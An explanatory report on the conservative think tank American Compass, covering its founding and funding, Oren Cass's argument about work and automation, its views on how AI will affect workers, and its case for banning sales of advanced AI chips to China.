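# American Compass on AI, Workers and Big Tech

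## What is American Compass, and what does it stand for?

American Compass is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. Its staff argue that the Republican Party should stop treating free markets and small government as the default answers to economic questions, and should use public policy to support workers, families and domestic industry. This report calls that position post-libertarian conservatism, though American Compass prefers "conservative economics". Its views on artificial intelligence (AI) come from this argument.

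### Founding, leadership and size

Oren Cass founded American Compass at the start of 2020. He had been a management consultant at Bain & Company and, according to his website, became domestic policy director of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign while still a student at Harvard Law School. In 2015 he joined the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, as a senior fellow. Cass told the Carnegie Endowment that he had skipped the usual summer fellowships and Hayek reading groups. He said he had always thought of himself as a conservative but had not quite seen how that connected to the market fundamentalism of the Wall Street Journal.

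Published accounts give Cass different titles. Tax filings in ProPublica's *American Compass Inc* list him as executive director through 2023 and chief economist in 2024. American Compass's current staff page, *Our Mission*, lists him as founder and chief economist, Abigail Ball as executive director, and Chris Griswold, a former aide to Marco Rubio, as policy director. Cass remains an officer and signed the organization's 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, as president and treasurer. The board that year included Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative in Donald Trump's first term, and Julius Krein, editor of the journal American Affairs.

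American Compass is small, with 13 employees and $2.2 million in spending in 2024. Much of its reach comes through a membership program for people in policy, law, media and academia. The program grew from about 186 members in 2024 to nearly 300 by the time of the *2025 Annual Report* (2026). About three dozen people from American Compass' staff, boards and membership took posts in the second Trump administration. In January 2025 it launched an online magazine, Commonplace, which also carries the American Compass Podcast and Cass's newsletter. In June 2026 it widened its scope beyond economics with a project on citizenship.

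### The argument about work

Cass made this argument before American Compass existed, in his book The Once and Future Worker (2018), and condensed it in an essay for The American Interest, *The Working Hypothesis* (2018). Since the 1950s, he writes, presidents of both parties have pictured the economy as a pie to be made bigger, with some of it redistributed if some slices are too small. In this view, success means that everyone can consume more. Cass calls this outlook "economic piety" and grants that it delivered what it promised. Output tripled between 1975 and 2015, spending on programs for poorer households quadrupled, and material living standards rose at every level of income.

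Yet it became harder to support a family with an ordinary job. Half of Americans born in 1980 earned less at thirty than their parents had at that age. The median high school graduate's income was less than 40 percent above the poverty line for a family of four, about a third of the margin in the 1970s. The suicide rate rose 24 percent between 1999 and 2014.

Cass argues that governments can redistribute income but not the ability to produce, and that people get their standing and purpose mostly from producing. In his account, when work disappears, fewer men marry, more couples divorce, and towns lose the ties that people form on the job. Children whose parents lose jobs do worse at school and later in life, so the next generation is less productive too. None of this shows up in gross domestic product at first. Cass therefore proposes what he calls the Working Hypothesis, which holds that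 long-term prosperity depends above all on a labor market in which workers can support strong families and communities, and that policy should put such a labor market first.

"Hypothesis" is the right word. The findings on divorce and children are evidence that losing work does damage. Showing that the labor market matters more than other influences on family life, such as religion, housing or the law, would take a different kind of evidence.

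Cass wants to keep the market but change the conditions under which it operates. He names five: the demand for work, the supply of skills, the market's boundaries (trade and immigration), the rules for bargaining, and taxes. To increase demand for work, he would let new factories meet the same pollution standards as existing ones. To improve skills, he would move money from college subsidies to vocational training. His most expensive idea is a wage subsidy that pays half the gap between a worker's hourly wage and a target. If the target were $15, someone earning $9 would receive another $3 an hour. Cass estimated that this would cost perhaps $200 billion a year, and he would fund it largely by converting existing safety-net programs. One drawback is that workers below the target lose fifty cents of subsidy for each extra dollar their employer pays.

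He rejects a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to every household, because it would make work optional. He also thought that the fear of mass automation behind many such proposals was misplaced. The economist James K. Galbraith (2019), reviewing the book from the left, read it as a call to scrap the philosophy of consumption, equality and the welfare state that had lasted from the Roosevelts through Richard Nixon.

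### From the book to a program

In June 2023 the organization published a full agenda, *Rebuilding American Capitalism: A Handbook for Conservative Policymakers*. In its opening essay, *Foreword*, Cass extends the complaint from wages to capitalism as a whole. He writes that Adam Smith's invisible hand explains how the pursuit of profit can serve the public but doesn't guarantee that it will. It works when investing and hiring at home is the best way to make money. When firms can earn more by moving production abroad, or traders by trading assets back and forth, profits rise and the country declines. Cass writes that corporate profits rose 185 percent over fifty years, while wages rose 1 percent. In 1985, a typical male worker needed 40 weeks of income to buy a family of four the essentials of middle-class life. In 2022, he needed 62 weeks.

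Cass places himself between libertarians and progressives. He says libertarians cannot accept that capitalism needs supports only government can supply, while progressives are too eager to have public programs provide whatever the market does not. In an interview for the Hewlett Foundation's *Modern conservatism's role in replacing neoliberalism*, he praised markets for protecting liberty and using local knowledge, but criticized the belief that a freer market is always better. He said the Reagan-era alliance of economic libertarians, social conservatives and Cold War hawks made sense against communism, but its approach no longer fits a world in which the main rival is China's state-led economy.

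The handbook's proposals fall under six topics. On trade, American Compass' *Global Tariff* calls for a uniform tax on all imports, starting at 10 percent. The rate would rise by five percentage points after each year of trade deficit and fall by five after a year of balance or surplus. American Compass reasons that a country with a trade deficit pays for part of its consumption with assets and promises of future payment, while its own industry loses customers. The handbook also proposes reducing economic ties with China.

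American Compass favors industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries, and would require some products to contain a minimum share of American-made parts. Its *National Development Bank* describes a public lender that would draw private money into critical industries, defense production and infrastructure, and cites a European program credited with attracting private capital worth fifteen times the public investment. The organization's proposals to curb financialization, the practice of running firms chiefly to produce returns for shareholders, include bankruptcy rules that put workers' interests first and limits on companies buying back their own shares.

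American Compass proposes a monthly payment to families that is tied to work, which couples could use to keep one parent at home. It also wants more apprenticeships and fewer jobs that require a bachelor's degree. It would change labor law to permit new forms of worker representation alongside traditional unions, as well as worker-led organizations that provide benefits.

Technology is not one of the six topics, and Cass does not mention AI in the foreword. He treats technology mainly as something Americans should make. He writes that the country has lost its edge in semiconductors, aerospace and robotics, and that its trade in advanced technology products went from a $60 billion surplus in 1992 to a $190 billion deficit in 2020. Software appears as a competitor for capital, since an application that reaches millions of users with a handful of employees can look like a better investment than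 a factory. The tariff and the development bank could help a chipmaker, but neither would regulate how firms build or use AI. More specific work came in 2025, when American Compass joined three other groups in publishing 27 proposals on technology and industry, and held a dinner discussion titled "AI, Friend or Foe of the American Worker?"

### Who pays for it

American Compass gets almost all of its revenue from donations, a large part of it from foundations better known for supporting progressive causes. The biggest of these is the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which funds a search for alternatives to "neoliberalism", its term for the markets-first policy of recent decades. Hewlett's *American Compass* grant page records $275,000 in February 2020, when the think tank was just starting out. Hewlett gave another $300,000 that June and $625,000 over two years in February 2021. It gave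 $250,000 in June 2021 for joint work with American Affairs, and $475,000 in January 2023.

Other donors of this kind include the Rockefeller Foundation and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder. Rockefeller's *American Compass Inc* page lists $225,000 for 2023 to 2025, for work on China, immigration, finance, industry and tax. Omidyar named American Compass among its grantees in 2020. Pinpoint Policy Institute (2026), a critic of Cass, has added up the money from what it calls liberal foundations. Its totals appear below beside the figures from the tax filings.

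| Year | Contributions | Expenses | From liberal foundations (Pinpoint's count) | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.56 million | $0.72 million | $1.16 million | 74% |
| 2021 | $1.79 million | $1.37 million | $0.88 million | 49% |
| 2022 | $1.02 million | $1.60 million | $0.75 million | 74% |
| 2023 | $2.46 million | $1.78 million | $0.88 million | 35% |
| 2024 | $2.62 million | $2.24 million | $1.70 million | 65% |

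Hewlett alone gave $1.25 million in 2024 by this count, and in November 2025 it pledged another $1.5 million over two years. Fox News reported that Hewlett had supplied 44.1 percent of the organization's funding from 2020 to 2023, but Hewlett's five grants come to about 28 percent of the contributions in the tax filings. Leaving the 2023 contributions out of the total produces the higher figure.

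Critics on the right infer that American Compass's funding explains its ideas. David McIntosh, president of the Club for Growth, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, told Fox News that Cass was "a paid-puppet of the left". Pinpoint's staff write that the organization's donor history calls its true ideology into question. In the statements Fox News quoted, American Compass defended its stance on deficits and did not address the grants. A Hewlett spokesperson said the foundation funds groups across the ideological spectrum. In NOTUS's *Why Foundations That Back Progressives Are Funding a Leading Conservative Think Tank*, Krein said people can fight over whether the Koch brothers or Hewlett pays, but he doubted that it meant anything. Krein is not a neutral source, since Hewlett also funds his journal.

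The strong version of the charge is unlikely. Cass published his thesis in 2018, more than a year before Hewlett's first grant, and he has kept positions that progressive donors would hardly pay for, such as looser pollution rules and less low-skilled immigration. The foundations more likely picked a conservative who already agreed with them about markets. A weaker concern remains, because an organization that gets nearly half its contributions from one donor has reason to consider that donor's priorities, and Hewlett's program director told NOTUS that continued support depends on a shared commitment to democratic principles.

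### Objections from free-marketers and from the left

Libertarians object to the program itself mainly because they think governments choose badly and because of its cost. Econlib's *The "New Right" Illusion* criticizes Cass for trusting politicians to steer markets toward chosen outcomes, arguing that a free market is simply free people making their own decisions. The National Taxpayers Union's *A Reality Check for American Compass's Version of Capitalism* estimates that the 10 percent tariff would be a $168 billion tax increase, based on 2022 imports and an assumed 20 percent fall in their volume. It also traces the tariff idea to bills that Democrats introduced in the 1980s and 1990s. A National Review columnist similarly wrote of the whole handbook that "we already have a political party that stands for that agenda."

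Cass's first answer is that free-market policy has already been tried. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *How free-market policymakers got it all wrong for decades* (2024), he said its advocates have "an empirical problem" because what they did on economics "did not work". He adds that the United States industrialized behind high tariffs and with heavy public investment. Any departure from the market's default looks expensive to someone who has already made efficiency the goal.

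This last reply answers the consumer-cost objection directly, though it persuades only those who share his view of what an economy is for. The appeal to the record is shakier because it depends on the measure used. Cass himself conceded in The American Interest that incomes look better or worse depending on how inflation is measured, and he rested his case on the decline of families and communities instead. He has less of an answer to the objection that government will make bad choices. Although a uniform tariff that moves by formula leaves officials little to decide, a development bank leaves them a great deal because someone has to pick the projects.

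Some critics on the left say the concern for labor is thin, a charge made in the headline of The New Republic's *Conservatives Aren't Serious About Empowering the Working Class*. Such critics could cite Cass's 2018 essay, in which he proposed turning federal employment law from a floor into a default, so that workers and employers could agree to overtime pay below time-and-a-half, or trade away safety rules for seats on a plant committee. Whether that helps workers depends on their bargaining power. In the handbook, Cass calls the existing unions "dysfunctional and sclerotic" but insists that capitalism needs a strong labor movement.

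American Compass can point to its actions in reply. It has backed bargaining across whole industries, which would set pay standards even at firms without a union, and its advisers include David Rolf, who founded a large local of the Service Employees International Union. The Teamsters union co-sponsored its 2025 gala, as did the investment firm BlackRock. Critics on the right take its support for unions seriously. A writer at the Capital Research Center called even "half-baked" too charitable a word for the labor plan, and objected that it would send money to a movement that fights for the cultural left.

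## What does American Compass think AI will do to workers?

Cass expects AI to make workers more productive over decades, much as earlier machines did, and he wants American firms to automate faster. He thinks whether workers gain depends on what firms do with the extra capacity and how much power workers have when the two sides divide the proceeds. He made the case in "Two Cheers for Automation", one of twelve pieces in American Compass' *For Whom the Machine Toils* (2025), a collection on technology and labor. In its overview of the collection, American Compass rejects both the labor activists who treat new technology as a threat and the libertarians who treat worker power as an obstacle to it.

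### A device that halves the work

In the American Compass essay, Cass imagines a "Worker Augmentation Module" that halves the time it takes to make a widget. Whatever form the module takes, a factory that needed two shifts to make 10,000 widgets a day now needs one. If it is a robotic arm, people call it automation and expect layoffs. If it is a phone app that puts the steps in a better order, they call it process improvement, and if it is a half-hour training exercise, they call it skill enhancement. Cass used a simpler version of this example in a 2018 Los Angeles Times piece, *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it's to help you*, where he asked whether anyone would say that training destroys jobs.

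The factory can keep making 10,000 widgets and drop a shift, or keep both shifts and make 20,000. It also has to pay for the device, so part of the saving goes to whoever builds it, perhaps well-paid American workers or a supplier in China. The rest goes to the firm's profits and its workers' wages.

Cass thinks high wages push firms to produce more, because well-paid workers buy more. He cites Henry Ford's doubling of wages to $5 a day in 1914 and the mid-twentieth century, when unions were strong and factory output grew even faster than productivity. This argument works better for a whole economy than for one factory. Suppose wages make up half the cost of a widget, and a free device halves the labor each widget takes. The cost then falls by a quarter, and the factory keeps all its workers only if a price cut of that size doubles its sales, which is true of few products. Any workers it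 lets go need other firms to be growing and hiring soon.

The early Industrial Revolution shows how new machines can harm workers. Output per worker rose sharply, but height and life expectancy fell, and children came to make up half of the textile workforce. Cass, drawing on the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, writes that good factory jobs for adults came only after governments regulated labor. He concludes that political conditions determined who gained from the machines. Those jobs also took decades to arrive, and a delay that long offers little help to people who lose work at the start.

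### How fast will it happen?

Cass's argument depends on the pace of automation. In the Los Angeles Times he conceded that automation would be "cause for concern" if it made workers redundant faster than new roles appeared. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has proposed 10 percent annual economic growth as the sign that computers have surpassed people, and Cass allows that technology might threaten workers in such an economy. He doesn't expect growth that fast. The economist Tyler Cowen, an optimist about AI, has suggested that it might add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth.

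Cass calculates that a gain near the bottom of that range, from 1.5 to 1.8 percent growth a year, would double output per worker in 39 years instead of 47. After 40 years, the faster-growing economy would produce about an eighth more, a worthwhile but not revolutionary gain.

Cass then considers a more dramatic case, in which, within 25 years, AI lets half of today's workers produce everything the whole workforce makes now. Output per worker would have to double, which takes growth of only 2.8 percent a year. Cass calls such a disruption unprecedented, but his own earlier figures show otherwise. Cass (2019), in *Automation Is Not What's Hurting Workers*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, reported that American productivity rose 99 percent between 1947 and 1972, which is the same 2.8 percent a year. The share of the population in work was no lower at the end of that period, which supports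 his case.

But doubling output per worker in ten years takes 7.2 percent annual growth, and doubling it in five takes almost 15 percent. People who fear mass unemployment are thinking of periods this short. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. RealClearBooks' *Work Will Always Matter* (2026) takes that forecast as a starting point.

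Cass gives four reasons for expecting gradual effects:

- People overrate a new invention beside the old ones they take for granted. Even with cars, electricity and computers, American output per person has never grown by more than 2.5 percent a year for long, according to the economist Robert Gordon.
- Deployment is slow. Fifty years after Thomas Edison lit a bulb from a generator, fewer than one in ten American farms had electricity.
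- Most jobs combine many tasks, and a machine that does some of them leaves a person to do the rest.
- New technology changes what a job involves. A driver whose truck steers itself might spend part of the day supervising a fleet from a control center and part of it unloading, earn more, and be home for dinner.

The comparison with electricity is the weakest of these. Farms had to wait for power lines, while AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. In American Compass' roundtable for the same collection, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said AI had reached in two years the level of adoption the internet reached in five.

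The argument about tasks has better support. In his 2019 brief, Cass contrasted two estimates of the share of American jobs that could be automated. An Oxford estimate that treated each occupation as a single unit put it at 47 percent, while a task-by-task study for the OECD put it at 9 percent. But the task argument holds only as long as machines cannot do the remaining tasks, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that some researchers expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could take over a whole job. Carnegie also reports that about three in five jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which supports Cass.

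Cass's record on timing is mixed. In 2019 he wrote that fully self-driving cars and trucks were at least decades away. He had quoted Waymo's chief executive on how long they would take. By 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

### The forecast a year later

Cass used programmers as his test case because they seemed to be the workers AI was most likely to replace. He cited a Stanford paper that found employers were hiring fewer beginners, but added that employment in software publishing and computer system design was less than 2 percent below its 2022 peak and 15 percent above its level five years earlier. He also cited an experiment by the research group METR in which AI tended to make programmers less productive. That result is obsolete as of late 2026, because METR studied tools from early 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since then.

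His forecast has held up so far for employment as a whole. Burgess (2026), in *Young people should be optimistic about AI*, reports The Economist's estimate that AI has created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000, with gains in skilled trades as well as offices. *The AI jobs bloodbath that keeps getting postponed*, from the free-market think tank AEI, describes rising employment and pay in much of white-collar work and a decline in routine clerical roles.

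The evidence on productivity also fits his point about slow deployment. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that AI brings large gains on individual tasks, but that these do not automatically lead to higher productivity or wages. Firms adopt the technology unevenly, and much depends on what else they invest in.

A mild first year cannot settle the dispute with Amodei, because his five-year prediction runs until 2030. Researchers also disagree about which workers to watch. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations rank low on current use of AI but high on potential exposure to it, and that measures of exposure conflict. In November 2026, Equitable Growth, a progressive research organization, still described the pace and size of job losses as uncertain in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*.

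### Did automation cost the factory jobs?

Much of Cass's confidence about AI comes from how he explains the loss of nearly five million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2018. Many politicians and economists blamed machines. Pete Buttigieg, then a mayor running for president, said automation had eliminated six jobs for every one lost to trade. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called technology's effect on the demand for labor one of the defining trends of the past 40 years.

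Cass reasons that employment growth is roughly output growth minus productivity growth, because a factory that makes 3 percent more with workers who are each 3 percent more productive needs the same number of workers. The figures below come from his 2019 brief, except the differences, which are calculated here.

| Period | Output growth per year | Productivity growth per year | Difference | Manufacturing jobs |
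|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1972 | 4.2% | 3.4% | +0.8 | Rose from 14.3 to 17.7 million |
| 1972–2000 | 3.0% | 3.1% | −0.1 | Held between about 17 and 19 million |
| 2000–2018 | 1.3% | 3.1% | −1.8 | Fell by nearly 5 million |

Manufacturing productivity grew no faster after 2000 than before, but output stalled. If output had kept growing at its 1950–2000 rate, Cass calculates, factories would have employed six million more people in 2018. He adds that American manufacturers used about 200 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 322 in Germany and 710 in South Korea. If machines were replacing people on the line, the number of production workers per manager should also have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 between 1993 and 2018, compared with a drop from 6.8 to 3.2 between 1947 and 1972.

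The subtraction proves little about what caused the losses. Cass calculated productivity here by dividing output by the number of workers, so the figures would agree whatever the cause. One could also use the same numbers to support Buttigieg. If output had grown at its actual 1.3 percent a year and productivity had not grown at all, factories would have needed about 26 percent more workers in 2018 than in 2000, and one could then blame productivity for the entire loss. Cass's comparison is better at explaining why the collapse came after 2000, since productivity had grown at the same rate for decades before then, but it cannot show why output slowed.

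*The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared American localities whose industries faced Chinese competition with localities whose industries did not. It attributed about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to imports from China. This "China shock" was large and hit some towns very hard, but by this estimate most of the decline had other causes.

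The output statistics are also doubtful. Statisticians count a faster computer as more output even when the factory ships the same number of machines. In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, Susan Houseman (2018) found that the computer industry accounts for most of the measured growth in manufacturing output, and that growth elsewhere was much weaker. This undermines the figures in Cass's table but helps his conclusion, because most factories were automating much more slowly than the average suggests. Trade probably caused more of the job losses than the automation explanation implies, though Cass has not shown that it caused most of them.

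By 2025 he was arguing that the country has too little automation. Manufacturing productivity had fallen over the past decade, he wrote, and construction productivity had been falling for fifty years, while jobs in law, finance and programming had grown rapidly alongside digital technology. He conceded in a parenthesis that AI might change the pattern in those three fields, which is a large concession because they are the occupations AI is best suited to affect.

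### What American Compass would do

Cass wants firms to use technology to expand. He blames financialization for making a smaller payroll a goal in itself, citing Wells Fargo, where 20 straight quarters of falling employment were a cause for celebration. Tariffs and industrial policy would make it more profitable to produce in the United States. Immigration limits would make labor scarcer, so employers would have to train people, raise pay or buy machines.

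Cass's example on immigration is farming, where the number of workers on H-2A seasonal visas grew from fewer than 50,000 in 2005 to more than 300,000 in 2023. Employers say they cannot find enough workers. Cass sees a shortage as a market signal that the jobs need to get better. Farms can improve the jobs if an affordable machine exists or if customers will accept higher prices. Otherwise, they may produce less.

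Cass also doesn't discuss the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, although AI is likely to affect those workers' occupations sooner than fruit picking. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, said in the roundtable that limited immigration should help wages in manual jobs keep up. He expects a glut of college graduates to hold down pay in professional jobs. Critics object to the immigration agenda for other reasons. UCLA IRLE (2025), a labor research institute, describes American Compass's program as a nativist "working-class nationalism" that supports organizing only when it is channeled and controlled.

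The other half of American Compass's program is giving workers more power. Its essay "Worker Power in the Age of AI" calls for new ways for employees to have a say in how their employers use technology. Marco Rubio and Jim Banks had earlier adapted one of the organization's labor papers into the TEAM Act, a bill to let employers and workers set up joint committees outside a union. Economists at the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute also blame unequal bargaining power for workers' losses, and think that policies aimed at AI would do little compared with broader measures to strengthen workers' position in wage bargaining.

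The Teamsters are the test of whether a union will accept this bargain. Their president, Sean O'Brien, said in American Compass' *On Implementation and Innovation* that bringing industry and jobs back to the United States is "not a bad thing". Cass summarizes O'Brien's position as saying that workers should support new technology if employers consult them and make sure they share in the gains. O'Brien's members are more wary of self-driving trucks. Teamsters Joint Council 7's *AI policy must put workers first* calls autonomous vehicles that wipe out good jobs "a direct attack on all of us". Cass's driver in the control center might be better off, but if a fleet needs only one supervisor for ten trucks, the other nine drivers can't get that job unless freight expands enormously.

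In their full conversation, American Compass' *Labor's Realignment in the AI Age with Sean M. O'Brien*, Cass and O'Brien also discussed the Faster Labor Contracts Act, Senator Josh Hawley's bill to stop employers from dragging out contract talks. The House passed it in June 2026, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). A faster first contract would help workers who have just formed a union, including any who want to bargain over AI.

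Another contributor to the collection argues that workers should own the machines through shares in their companies. Shares would give them part of the profit even if wages lagged. But this would also tie their savings to their employer, so workers at a failing firm could lose their jobs and their savings at once. Nor would it help people whose employer lost its business to a competitor with better AI.

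The training proposals are more conventional. Cass would subsidize employers who hire inexperienced people and put them on a path to better work. Sigelman would build on skills that displaced workers already have and keep supporting them after their first new job, which is often a step down.

### Where the roundtable disagreed

The four participants in American Compass' roundtable differed most on whether AI breaks with the past. Chris Griswold was "not (yet) convinced" that it does, because firms still face the same incentives to cut staff or to expand. Sigelman thought AI could displace far more workers than the internet had, since it imitates human tasks. Clark thought familiar patterns were playing out much faster.

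Cass asked whether governments should ever slow adoption, given that globalization had hurt people who could not adapt in time. Sigelman said no, because American firms would fall behind foreign rivals, hurting American workers. Clark wanted better data on where AI is spreading before anyone decides, and warned that rules on adoption tend to accumulate, as they did in nuclear power. But he said it might be time to tax automation or subsidize the workers it displaces if a dollar spent on AI brought in $100 of revenue with hardly any human work. Clark's company sells AI, so his openness to a tax is more surprising than his reluctance to regulate adoption.

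Griswold doubted that compensation could be enough, because it doesn't account for what work does for a person's dignity. Sigelman suggested long-term wage insurance, which would top up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs, but admitted it has no track record.

They also disagreed about who can steer the technology. Griswold said the balance between helping workers and replacing them is not inevitable. Clark was less sure, since AI systems are general tools that customers adapt to their own purposes. He said people at Anthropic had gone back and forth on how far they could shift the balance. Sigelman thought employers had more control than AI companies. He also questioned whether helping and replacing workers are alternatives, because in his data the jobs with the most automation also show the most augmentation. He expected experienced workers to gain bargaining power as their knowledge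 became more valuable. That would help people in mid-career but hurt beginners, who need a first job to get the experience.

### What the public expects

American Compass has also polled the public about AI, in a survey called "Why the AI Pessimism?" Its subtitle summarizes the result as "Americans fear worse jobs, little focus on everyday lives". Cass also worries about bad jobs rather than mass unemployment. He defines a secure job as one that pays more than $40,000 a year and comes with health insurance, paid time off, and predictable hours and earnings. Only 40 percent of American jobs met that definition in 2023.

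Other polls show that many people expect jobs to disappear. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*, 71 percent said that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent expected more jobs. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 (*Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, respondents expected AI to speed up economic growth without adding jobs. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them, so the result does not depend on the wording of one question.

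Cass hopes to win support for faster automation by promising workers a share of the gains, but few expect one. In Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a poll the progressive group ran with Ipsos, 51 percent of workers thought AI at work would benefit only or mostly owners and executives, while 6 percent thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers. Forty-six percent of workers with a college degree believed AI would improve their own job, compared with 19 percent of those with a high school education, the group American Compass most wants to help.

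## Why does American Compass want to stop selling AI chips to China?

American Compass thinks that selling advanced AI chips to China would repeat the mistakes that lost the United States its lead in solar panels and telecommunications. These chips train and run AI models, and the best come from American firms such as Nvidia. American Compass wants a complete ban on selling Chinese buyers these chips or the most advanced machines that make them.

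### A "hard break"

The ban is part of a broader plan to separate the American and Chinese economies, which American Compass set out in *A Hard Break from China* (2023). The paper's stated aim, given in its subtitle, is to protect the American market from "subversion" by the Chinese Communist Party.

The plan applies Cass's argument about profit and the public interest to China, where officials offer foreign manufacturers subsidies or demand their technology in return for market access. American Compass therefore considers China's economic model a bigger threat than its military. It writes that China would remain a corrosive influence even if it disarmed tomorrow, and it criticized the Biden administration for protecting a short list of military technologies while leaving most other trade unrestricted.

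American Compass would bar American firms from forming joint ventures in China, transferring technology there or investing in Chinese companies. It would also stop Chinese entities from buying American companies and land, and end China's right to the same tariff rates as most other countries. Basic trade could continue if it were balanced and the United States did not depend on China for essential supplies. At home, the government would use industrial policy to rebuild critical industries. American Compass admits that breaking with China would be expensive and that nearly every step would fail an economist's usual cost-benefit test.

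The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States, looks like the industrial policy this plan calls for. American Compass criticized the law's "guardrails", which limit how much recipients can invest in China. A firm with large plans there can turn the subsidy down, so the limits discourage some of the firms Congress wanted to attract. American Compass would instead ban such investment for everyone. That would remove the reason to refuse the subsidy, but it would also impose costs on firms that never asked for public money.

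### The four stages

American Compass applied this thinking to AI in "Stop Selling the Rope: Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook". The latest post it cites is from October 23, 2025, which puts the paper in late 2025. The title alludes to a remark often credited to Lenin, that capitalists will sell communists the rope to hang them with.

American Compass summarizes China's method as "Acquire → Indigenize → Dominate → Weaponize". Chinese firms get foreign technology through joint ventures or forced transfers, then develop their own versions. Subsidies let them undercut foreign competitors until they control the market. The government can then use other countries' dependence on Chinese products to pressure them.

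The paper gives examples of industries that China has come to lead. By 2021 China had more than 80 percent of the world market for solar panels, although Americans had pioneered much of the technology. Huawei became the leading supplier of 5G equipment. China also makes 75 percent of lithium-ion batteries and processes 90 percent of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Yet when China was about to join the World Trade Organization, the Clinton White House called the deal "A Clear Win for U.S. High Technology", and 200 technology executives supported closer trade.

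Rare earths are the best example of the last stage, because China has repeatedly restricted exports to gain political advantage. The figures for solar panels and batteries show that Chinese firms came to dominate, but not that American technology was the main reason or that China has used its position to put pressure on other countries. American Compass also chose industries in which China had already succeeded.

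The comparison works better for chipmaking machines than for chips. A Chinese partner in a joint venture can learn how to make the product, while a company that buys a finished Nvidia processor learns much less about making one. For chips, American Compass relies more on the argument that the computing power itself is valuable, because Chinese firms could use it while they develop replacements.

### Why not sell only to civilians?

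American Compass argues that no one can reliably separate civilian AI from military AI. Software that plans a company's deliveries can also plan an army's, and a system that inspects factory parts can help guide a weapon. The Chinese government draws on private firms and universities for military technology under a strategy called Military-Civil Fusion, which Xi Jinping supervises personally. The People's Liberation Army wants to complete its modernization by 2035, and its planners see AI as the last stage, with uses in missile guidance, target detection and drone swarms.

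American Compass adds that a senior State Department official has said the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek aids China's military. It also reports that the army made several requests for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Its source for the requests is a post on X by Michael Sobolik, a China analyst, which is weak support for an important claim.

The argument is persuasive against licenses that rely on a buyer's promise, because a data center's operator can switch from commercial to military work without outsiders noticing. It does not show how much the army would gain from each extra chip. If military work needs only a small part of China's computing power, the army could run it on Chinese-made chips, and a ban would mostly hold back commercial AI.

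American Compass would count that as a success too. It expects AI to raise productivity throughout the economy, and regards faster growth in China as a loss for American competitiveness. Chips are also scarce, so a sale to China can leave an American customer waiting. Nvidia's managers have no reason to consider these harms to the country when they set prices, so American Compass wants policymakers to decide whether to allow the sales.

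### How far behind is China?

A ban will do more damage to Chinese AI if Chinese firms cannot make enough chips themselves. American Compass cites an estimate that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, including 650,000 of its better model, the 910C. It puts American production, much of it in Taiwan, at the equivalent of 3.67 million Nvidia B300s. Each B300 is about five times as powerful as a 910C, so American output was equivalent to roughly 18.4 million 910Cs. Huawei's output was 4.4 percent of that if every Ascend counts as a 910C, or about 4 percent if each older Ascend counts as half of one.

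The result depends on the conversion rate. American Compass also cites an estimate that three 910Cs match one Nvidia B200, a slightly older chip than the B300. At that rate, Huawei's output would be about 7 percent of the American total. Adding China's smaller chipmakers would raise the figure, but the gap would still be very large.

China has a bigger share of the computing power already in use, partly because its companies have bought American chips. American Compass reports that only two of 22 notable Chinese AI models were trained on Chinese chips. In the Washington Post article *Trump's reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder*, Cass wrote that the American share of AI computing power had risen from 51 to 74 percent since October 2022, while China's had fallen from 33 to 14 percent. He credits export controls, the legal limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad. Some of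 the change would probably have happened anyway, because American companies were spending enormous sums on data centers.

American Compass cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei would make only 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips in 2026, less than half as many as in 2025. The firm attributed the drop to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The forecast covers only the 910C, so it could be right even if Huawei switched to a newer chip and made as many chips overall. American Compass also cites a Financial Times report that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips.

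Evidence from 2026 is indirect. *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026), an article for the technology think tank ITIF, reports that Chinese companies still seek Nvidia's most powerful processors, including through data centers abroad. That suggests Chinese chips are still too few or too weak for what developers want, but it doesn't show how many chips Huawei made.

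### Five recommendations, and how to reach foreign firms

American Compass recommends that the government:

- Ban sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese entities, including shell companies, and stop them from renting the chips remotely. The limits would cover Nvidia's H100 and H200.
- Ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment.
- Give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Three reported smuggling cases brought in more than twice its annual enforcement budget.
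- Require technology that verifies the location of controlled chips and machines.
- Set up a secure channel through which people can report smuggling.

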